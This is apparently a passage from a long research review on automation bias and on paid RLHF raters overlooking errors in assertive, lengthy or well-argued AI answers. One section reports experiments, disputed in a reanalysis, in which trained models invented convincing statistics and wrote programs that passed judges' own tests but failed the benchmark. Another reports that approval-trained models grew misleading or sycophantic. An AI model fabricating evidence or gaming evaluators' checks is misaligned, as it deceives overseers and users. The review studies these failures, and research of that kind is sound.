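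Students who rejected a wrong answer usually did not find the right one. Across both groups, they rejected wrong advice 69 times and solved the puzzle in 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time. Many students who distrusted ChatGPT apparently had little other basis for choosing an answer.

### Telling right advice from wrong

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. The share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts is the false positive rate, and anyone can reduce it to zero by rejecting everything. A useful measure of a reviewer's judgment therefore has to include the right outputs too. Psychologists often use a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

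d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious they are.

The formula gives a d′ of about 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it when applied to the group averages from Puppart and Aru. The standard model predicts that if these students had compared a right answer with a wrong one, as annotators do, they would have preferred the right answer about 70% of the time without the lesson and 60% with it. The sample is too small to establish that the lesson made their judgment worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

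The lesson made students 17.7 percentage points less likely to accept ChatGPT's right answers and 7.2 points more likely to reject its wrong ones. With those effects, it would lead to more correct decisions overall only if ChatGPT were right less than 29% of the time.

Thinking for longer did not clearly help students tell ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones either. Those who spent longer on its wrong answers adopted fewer of them, but the same was true of its right answers. These are correlations, and students may have spent longer on solutions they already doubted.

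Other researchers have found that distrusting AI advice can lead to mistakes. Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI whose quality fell during the experiment. Calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, the research centre behind the study. In the field study *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students answered wrongly after ignoring a correct suggestion from ChatGPT in 46 attempts, and after following an incorrect one in 13. These counts do not prove that students were too sceptical, because when a chatbot is usually right, people have more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

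### Physicians with twenty hours of training

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues published a stronger test of professional training than a four-minute text, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

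Three other physicians, who did not know the participants' group assignments, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the average scores cover all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, reasoning scores on those three fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average for the flawed group includes people who may never have seen the errors.

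The trial shows that physicians can complete substantial training and still do much worse when a model's advice is wrong. It cannot show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained physicians for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect correct advice helping one group as well as wrong advice misleading the other.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) describes an experiment that included people without AI, who answered 27% of the questions correctly. People who could ask a model that was usually wrong on these questions got only 9% right, so the advice hurt their accuracy. Paying people for accuracy raised the figure to 16%, recovering about two fifths of the loss. Motivation, one of Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a bias, helped here but was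 far from enough.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. An employer can change that order without relying on anyone to stay aware.

### Inaccurate medical answers that people trust

Patients have less medical knowledge than physicians to check an answer against. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from an online health service, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers high in accuracy and 44% low. The researchers showed a selection of the answers to 300 people without medical expertise in three experiments.

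Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies, and often said they would follow the advice. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their correct ones. They found the low-accuracy answers (4.56 on a five-point scale) about as easy to understand as the high-accuracy ones (4.53), and easier than the doctors' replies (4.32).

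The comparison may exaggerate how badly people judge medical advice. An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The doctors' replies were also sometimes hurried and full of typing errors, which could have made participants trust them less than their content deserved. Nobody warned the participants that an answer might be inaccurate, so the study shows how people judge such answers without help.

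### Warnings and lessons that improved discrimination

A warning did improve judgment in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were correct, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. For example, the researchers had the model add a "pale violet hue" to a correct answer about a colour for the subtle version, and a neon green that space agencies were keeping secret for the obvious one. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

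The warning lowered accuracy ratings for both subtle and obvious fabrications but not for correct answers. The share of obvious fabrications that people recognised as inaccurate rose from 48% to 57%. The share for subtle ones rose from 25% to 32%, so people still missed most of them.

Nahar and colleagues also gave participants "like" and "dislike" buttons modelled on ChatGPT's. The warning led people to dislike more of the false answers but did not significantly change how many they liked, so a developer who trained only on likes would gain almost nothing from the warning. Across both groups, people liked 52% of the answers with subtle fabrications.

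A longer lesson showed some promise in a French school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, evaluated the model's answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, these 76 pupils and 40 others used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers.

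Pupils from the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to good and incomplete prompts when judging whether an answer was correct. They also asked a follow-up question after 59% of the incomplete prompts they accepted, compared with 28% in the other group. Their final scores were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. They also compared pupils' judgments with the quality of the prompt, which usually predicted the quality of the answer, rather than checking each answer the pupils saw.

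The table compares how people treated good and bad material without and with each lesson or warning.

| | Good material | Bad material | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers adopted (Puppart and Aru) | 80.9% → 63.2% | 55.9% → 48.7% | 25.0 → 14.5 points |
| Suggested prompts accepted (Clerc and colleagues) | 79.2% → 74.4% | 66.7% → 51.5% | 12.5 → 22.9 points |
| Accuracy rating out of 5, subtle fabrications (Nahar and colleagues) | 3.98 → 4.00 | 3.29 → 3.13 | 0.69 → 0.87 |
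| Accuracy rating out of 5, obvious fabrications (Nahar and colleagues) | 3.98 → 4.00 | 2.56 → 2.30 | 1.42 → 1.70 |

Only the gap shows whether people discriminated better. In the French study, the wider gap for prompts could be due to chance, since d′ did not differ significantly (0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without).

Differences in prior knowledge are one likely reason for the mixed results. Nahar's questions were on general topics, and the fabrications often clashed with common sense, so a warning could prompt people to use what they already knew. Nahar and colleagues suggest that extra motivation helps only people who have enough ability or prior knowledge. When Puppart and Aru's students rejected ChatGPT's answer, they mostly could not solve the puzzle themselves, so doubting the answer did little to help. Practice may also matter, since the French pupils rehearsed evaluating answers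 and the Estonian students only read about it.

### What an awareness duty can secure

A duty of awareness can ensure that overseers receive the warning and know they may overrule the system. A warning like Nahar's may also help them catch a few more of the errors they could recognise. It cannot give them the knowledge they need to recognise other errors, and the physicians' trial suggests that even experts with long training will miss many.

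The duty will also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, it is rarely possible to prove from a single bad decision that automation bias caused it. Sometimes people disagree about what the right decision is, for instance about whether a hiring system has treated applicants fairly. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, such as how quickly reviewers approved each case.

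Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they think lawmakers would find this too costly to require everywhere. Such a test would need to include correct outputs as well as planted errors, because otherwise a company could pass by making its reviewers suspicious of everything. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the law may already encourage this, because developers could comply by making their systems' outputs sound less certain. Rejecting good recommendations would harm the organisations using the systems and the people whose cases they decide.

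For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Both people could still defer to the machine, but an inspector can check that they each confirmed the match without having to establish what either was aware of.

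## Well-argued wrong answers: experiments with paid raters

Unlike people who use AI advice to solve a problem, paid raters only have to judge the answer in front of them, but developers may train a model on their judgments. In several experiments, raters overlooked many of the mistakes in answers that were assertive, detailed or well argued. In almost all of these experiments, researchers did not tell raters which cue might mislead them. The raters may have had an impression they could not correct, or they may have had no good way to check the answers.

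### Assertive answers and overlooked mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) reported what appears to be the first controlled test of whether an AI answer's tone affects the mistakes raters notice. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models either no instruction about style or an instruction to sound assertive, cautious, complex or simple. For the assertive style, they told the models to respond as if they knew the topic very well.

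Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error. Tone can also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

| Style | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers | 21% |
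| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |

Crowdworkers missed most factual errors in ordinary answers and nearly all of them in assertive ones. They marked the fewest errors in assertive answers, although the researchers found nearly the most there. They marked the most in cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. Complex language did not have this effect. Crowdworkers marked about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

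The figures are rough, since 300 answers in five styles is about 60 each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers, so assertive answers may not really have contained more mistakes. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between the two groups of judges is much too large for a few doubtful labels to explain.

The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia but were not warned about tone. They probably did not check much. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

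An attention check in the same study revealed a halo effect. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, although irrelevance does not make an answer's facts less accurate and the instructions asked raters to judge each kind of error separately.

Other raters, who gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, penalised refusals most and factual errors much less. More assertive answers tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), though a correlation cannot show whether assertiveness made answers seem better or good answers seemed more assertive. Errors affected the overall score more when raters had to look for them first.

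### Style and length without extra accuracy

Raters can also misjudge how two models compare overall. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online. Seventy-one crowdworkers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good or better.

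The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Training raised the share of answers with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, the imitation model used one too 81% of the time, up from 13%. But on a test of factual questions, the larger model's score fell from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can easily mistake a confident style for accuracy. Their evidence is indirect, because the factual test used different questions from the ones the crowdworkers saw. The training also made the models much better at following instructions, so some of their high ratings were deserved. GPT-4 showed a similar preference when used as the judge, which suggests that replacing human raters with a model would not have solved the problem.

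In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of length more directly. They showed 179 people a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked them how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

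People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person would rate a right answer above a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%. If these people had compared pairs of answers, as annotators do, they would have picked the right one only slightly more often than by guessing.

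The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39% of the time. Participants who saw trivia questions were told not to look anything up.

A confident tone can be informative. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers about 75% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgments became more accurate. As with fluency, training will weaken this signal if raters reward confidence whether or not it is justified.

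### Training a model and then testing the raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with a standard RLHF algorithm and then tested whether people could still judge the outputs. They distinguish three rewards: correctness, the verdict of a person with limited time, and the automatic score used in training. They hypothesized that training on the automatic score would also raise human approval, because the score has the same weaknesses as human judges, but would not make the outputs more correct.

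One task was to answer questions about stories that averaged 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Readers without a time limit had already established which answer was right. The other task was to write Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

Wen and colleagues ran the reading experiment with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different models. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because human judges in a pilot study had usually written a few simple tests of their own.

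The human judges had good reason to be careful. The 35 people who judged reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the story in front of them and three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct judgment or $1.50 for a wrong one. During practice, the researchers had dropped judges who agreed blindly with the model. Ten students with Python experience judged programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, and earned $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

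| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted (false positive rate) | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points in the three experiments. On the reading task, judges made more mistakes overall after training, and with the task-specific reward model they did worse than a coin toss. Greater leniency alone does not explain this. About half of the answers were right, so judges who simply accepted more of everything would have gained about as many correct judgments as they lost.

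The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

Fluency cannot explain the programming result, because the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. Judges who could not follow the logic relied on running tests, and the programs often passed them. One program passed all four tests that a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) but made more mistakes.

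### A reading model that could not see the story

The training had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran the published code for the reading task and noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. They found two likely causes:

- The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question.
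- The reward model never saw the story. It received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to tell whether it was.

A model trained this way can do little more than guess an answer and defend it persuasively. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, which do not include the story, but the paper does not discuss the omission. Chandna and colleagues report that the original team considers limited information a realistic part of the design, and that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full stories either.

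This defence has some merit, since a rater with three minutes cannot read the whole story, though even a rushed rater can look for a quotation in it. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the judges in the earlier study had other helpful information.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. To fit it, they switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at about 50%.

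In a further run, they kept the newer model but removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from being able to see the story. When they reproduced the original experiment, the reward had risen while accuracy fell, but that did not happen in this run. The older model or another detail of the set-up must therefore have contributed to that pattern, which complicates their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible.

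The reanalysis undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF made the models more misleading. A developer would normally make sure that a model is given the text it has to answer questions about, and with that change the model learned to answer correctly rather than to persuade. But Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments. They did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

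The finding about human judges still holds, however the model came to argue so well. The judges had access to the story and had money at stake, but they accepted far more wrong answers when the arguments were better. The reanalysis included no human judges, so it cannot show how often people would accept the remaining mistakes of the 72% accurate model.

Other evidence suggests that training on approval can produce misleading answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also led to more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that RLHF creates an incentive to mislead and that products trained on user feedback have become misleading as a result, as GPT-4o seems to have in April 2025. But they question how far this applies to feedback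 from paid annotators.

### Cues that did not sway raters

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that grade answers, found that some cues had no measurable effect on people. The researchers changed how an answer was presented but not its content. They made the wording longer or shorter, made the tone scholarly or emotional, or added academic references or "citation needed" tags. In other versions, they added a note about earlier reviewers' opinions, the author's social group or how carefully someone had revised the text.

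To check that these changes did not affect quality, the researchers had computer science graduate students compare each altered answer with the original on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equal. Three students rated each of 250 pairs per cue. For all six cues, the average ratings for factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality were between 2.94 and 3.04.

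Xu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, with a margin of 0.3 points in either direction, and every cue passed. The cues affected an AI judge, Llama 3.1 8B, much more. On a ten-point scale, its average score fell by 1.56 points when a note was added that most reviewers disliked the answer, and by 0.79 points when citations were missing.

The students had an unusually easy task because they saw the same answer with and without the cue, side by side, and could tell that the content had not changed. Hosking's crowdworkers, by contrast, never saw a cautious version of an assertive answer. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they analysed favourable and unfavourable versions separately. If they combined them, a preference for longer answers and a dislike of shorter ones could have cancelled out.

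The tests could not detect very small biases either. If ratings follow a bell curve, a 52% preference for longer answers would shift the average by about 0.03 points, too little to detect in 250 pairs. By the earlier calculation with β, even a preference that slight can matter in training. Still, the results are evidence against large effects, at least among nine graduate students who could compare the two versions directly.

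### Unable to check, or unmoved by the truth

None of these studies randomly assigned some raters to learn about the cue, so none of them yields a persistence share. They also gave raters very different chances to check an answer:

| Study | Warned about the cue? | What raters could use to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | No | Web search, but typically under three minutes per pair |
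| Gudibande and colleagues | No | Mainly their own knowledge |
| Steyvers and colleagues | No | Mainly their own knowledge |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | No | The story, for three minutes |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | No | Their own tests, for ten minutes |
| Xu and colleagues | No, but the cue was visible | The original answer |

In most of these cases, raters could not check the answers properly. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, Wen's judges had time to read only a fifth of the average story. The programming judges did run tests, but the tests were too simple to expose the faults. These raters were like someone who calls the Müller-Lyer lines unequal because they have no ruler, so their mistakes do not show that the impression would persist after a proper check.

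More time and better tools might help raters a good deal, because persuasive wrong answers often contain a definite error to catch. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no plainly false ones. Plainly false statements are usually easier to check than a misleading choice of facts.

But a rater who knows which answer is false may still choose it. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT responses about events too recent for the model to know. They told participants that in one response ChatGPT admitted it might not know the answer and in the other it gave false information. People preferred the false response 69.6% of the time. In a similar experiment, participants also had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen response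 was true, and they still preferred the false response 68% of the time.

Checking made more difference in another pair of experiments. People chose between an ordinary response and the same response with its true statements underlined and its false ones crossed out. They preferred the unmarked version 60% of the time. This fell to 51% when, after choosing, they had to judge a sentence from the response and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. The delay itself may have encouraged them to choose the marked version, since the markings made the question easier.

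These results measure preference rather than belief. People may have liked a response that at least attempted the question, and some found the unmarked text neater. The sample was also odd. In the second experiment on false responses, participants with a bachelor's degree chose the false response 76% of the time, but those with graduate degrees chose it only 16% of the time.

RLHF, however, learns from preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 69.6% preference for the false response gives it a score advantage of about 0.8, even though the researchers had told every rater that it was false.

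## What annotators are told, and whether instructions change their ratings

Employers usually give paid annotators written guidelines, some of which tell them not to reward length or false certainty. Adding such an instruction takes almost no effort, so it would be the easiest remedy if it stopped these qualities from influencing ratings, but so far there is little evidence that it does.

Most companies disclose little about their raters. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta reported using 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference modelling in Llama 3 but gave no further details. OpenAI published part of its instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and NVIDIA has published the guidelines for its HelpSteer datasets, which anyone can use to train a reward model.

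### Expertise, pay and time

OpenAI hired its raters through Upwork and Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that candidates ranked sample answers and flagged sensitive content, and that the researchers looked for people whose labels matched their own at least 75% of the time. The researchers also answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this approach "extension" because the raters extend the designers' judgment to more examples.

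NVIDIA's standards for annotators have risen over time. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 Americans took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 people and at least three ratings per response. The newest dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Those who rated science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who rated code needed experience as software engineers. Annotators could search the web but not use AI tools. For each pair of answers, they scored both on five scales, wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful each one was, chose between them and explained the choice. They skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice.

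Press reports describe harder conditions among Google's contractors. GlobalLogic paid its US raters $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, and one said she felt pressure to work faster on topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. In a Guardian report reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), another rater said tightening constraints made her question the quality of her work. Google replied that such ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. Bloomberg had earlier found that raters of Google's Bard chatbot worked to deadlines as short as three minutes. They assessed answers on medication doses and state laws without specific expertise, according to OSnews.

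Three minutes may not be unusually short, since the median comparison in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of rating methods, took 1.92 minutes. A rater can know the rule about length and still not have time to check whether the longer answer's extra paragraphs are correct.

### Instructions about length, tone and flattery

OpenAI's instructions give "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as one example of helpful behaviour. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

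NVIDIA gave raters more explicit instructions about length. It told them to penalise unnecessary verbosity and to choose the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied (*HelpSteer2-Preference*; Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 version of the guidelines keeps the tie-break and adds that in most cases verbosity "should have no direct impact on preference ranking". Irrelevant detail should count against an answer's clarity, and missing information against its correctness.

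The tie-break rule avoids the hardest of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, since raters don't have to estimate how many points length has added. But it applies only when a rater sees a tie, which won't happen if length has already made one answer seem more thorough.

NVIDIA tells raters to prefer better formatting, so it deliberately rewards a feature that can also mislead them. Its 2024 guidelines favour answers that express uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, but this helps only if the rater knows that it has none. The instruction closest to addressing flattery is to prefer answers that push back on a false premise, which would not cover excessive praise or agreement with a user's opinion. The leaked Surge AI guidelines that Futurism describes deal with safety topics such as medical advice and hate speech.

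Raters may learn as much from worked examples as from rules, and NVIDIA's examples sometimes favor the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. In the published examples of a "slightly better" and a "better" answer, the longer answer is preferred both times. The sample explanation for the "slightly better" answer, which is about photosynthesis, lists its style, formatting and additional facts as strengths. But in an example from the HelpSteer2 scoring guidelines, where the prompt asks for a yes or a no, the answer "No" gets full marks for helpfulness and a complete sentence gets one point less.

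### Whether raters stop rewarding length

Raters seem to become less impressed by length across the two older NVIDIA datasets. The correlation between an answer's length in characters and its helpfulness score fell from 0.20 in HelpSteer to 0.08 in HelpSteer2, which means length accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores in the first and less than 1% in the second. The correlation between rated verbosity and helpfulness fell further, from 0.26 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues conclude that raters were less influenced by verbosity in HelpSteer2.

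The instructions probably don't explain the change, because NVIDIA took most of the HelpSteer2 guidelines from HelpSteer. The answers changed much more. Stronger models wrote them, and their average length tripled, from about 500 to 1,500 characters. An extra sentence often improves a short answer more than a long one, so the correlation could have fallen even if raters felt the same as before.

Datasets with looser controls do not provide a clear contrast either. HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, relied on crowdworkers with limited quality checks, yet *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length only modestly affected which responses people chose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of several preference datasets. When only one of two answers used list formatting, it won 65.5% of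 the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. But the answers with lists may have been better in other ways, and some of Skywork's labels came from AI models rather than people.

To isolate each cue, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like, while keeping other features the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue. On average, the cues correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a reward model trained on Skywork (0.36). Lists were an exception, because people favored them about as much as the reward models did. For the other cues, much of the bias may arise after the ratings are collected, during reward model training. If longer answers in the training data also tend to be better, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and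 no instruction to raters would prevent that.

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, came closer to testing an instruction. They asked 30 people which of two descriptions they would rather receive if they could not see an image. The instructions warned everyone that a long description can be less informative than a short one, and asked them to bear this in mind, because raters often use length as a shortcut. Participants preferred descriptions with more detail to padded ones, such as one that described three girls playing a video game as "a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity".

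The result does not show that the instruction worked, because every participant received it. The padded and detailed descriptions were also about equally long, so participants could not have chosen between them by length. A proper test would vary both the instruction and the padding, and include long answers whose length is justified. Petty's students overcorrected for a speaker they disliked, and raters told that longer is not better might similarly start to rate useful detail down.

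### The reasons raters write down

NVIDIA also uses raters' explanations of their choices to argue that its guidance works. When a language model classified the explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference, 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% mentioned whether an answer matched the user's views or writing style. Earlier research had found that such factors substantially influence human judgments. Wang and colleagues take the rarity of these mentions as a sign that the guidance kept raters focused on substance.

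But raters who know which criteria count will naturally explain their ratings in those terms. Nisbett and Wilson's students sincerely denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives another reason to doubt raters' explanations of their choices. In its experiment on RLHF annotation, people did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preference for the opposite one, so they could mistake the answer they had rejected for the one they had chosen.

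In the 2025 dataset, 31.2% of explanations contained a word related to length, despite the instruction that length should rarely matter. This doesn't prove that raters ignored the instruction. The list of words included "detailed" and "comprehensive", which can describe content, and raters could use length to break ties.

### Training with examples and scoring with rubrics

Examples and practice might succeed where a written rule fails, but an early attempt was discouraging. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) found that untrained people could not distinguish human writing from stories, news articles and recipes by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The researchers tried training people with detailed instructions, annotated examples, and human and machine texts side by side. With examples, people paid more attention to content and suspected more texts of being machine-written,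 but no method made them significantly more accurate across all three kinds of text.

Training worked better in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), where people compared routes through a simple grid world. Some learned to judge a route by its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best available choice. Reward functions learned from their preferences led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from an untrained group's. The trained group had a definite quantity to look for, whereas Clark's participants had to detect a difference without a reliable sign of it. A rater who must decide how much a polished tone has inflated their opinion of an answer is closer to the position of Clark's participants.

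A rubric is meant to make rating more definite by listing criteria for raters to score one at a time. JudgmentBench tested rubrics against simple comparison, using answers of known relative quality and checking how well each method recovered their order. Rubric scoring was less accurate and took a median of 4.73 minutes, more than twice as long as a comparison. The advantage of comparison held for raters with different amounts of experience.

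Raters chose the better answer in 66.9% of comparisons, about 17 percentage points above chance, and the researchers estimate that length could account for about two thirds of this margin. They caution that this need not be a bias, because the better answers in their data also tended to be longer. A rater who simply liked long answers would have done well on this data but would do harm in RLHF, because a model can learn to write longer answers that are no better.

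Comparison looks worse in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the parts of a rubric that matter most for safety. The two studies do not contradict each other, because whether a preference for length helps or hurts depends on whether longer answers are better in that setting. A developer who uses only comparisons may not find out whether they are.

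### How a shared bias raises agreement

Developers often judge the quality of ratings by how well raters agree. NVIDIA uses a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was initially 0.489. NVIDIA then raised it by discarding ratings, without any rater changing theirs. Keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair, and dropping pairs on which even those differed widely, raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878.

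A bias that raters share makes them agree more. Suppose two answers are equally good and each of two raters has an 80% chance of choosing the longer one. They would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whereas raters who did not care about length would agree only 50% of the time. If the longer answer appears first in half the pairs, kappa is 0.36 for the biased raters and 0 for the unbiased ones. An instruction that removed the bias would therefore lower agreement and make the ratings look less reliable.

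Filtering can then strengthen the bias. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which both raters agree, the longer answer wins 94% of them (0.64 / 0.68) instead of 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its score advantage doubles from about 1.4 to 2.8.

Filtering is still useful because it removes careless ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues excluded about half of the HelpSteer2 annotations, and a reward model trained on the rest chose correctly in 88.8% of cases on a standard test. The same base model trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1%, although the answers and the rating process also differed between the two datasets. But the annotators a filter removes may differ from the rest in more than how careful they are. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues excluded the least consistent annotators from their analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether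 something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

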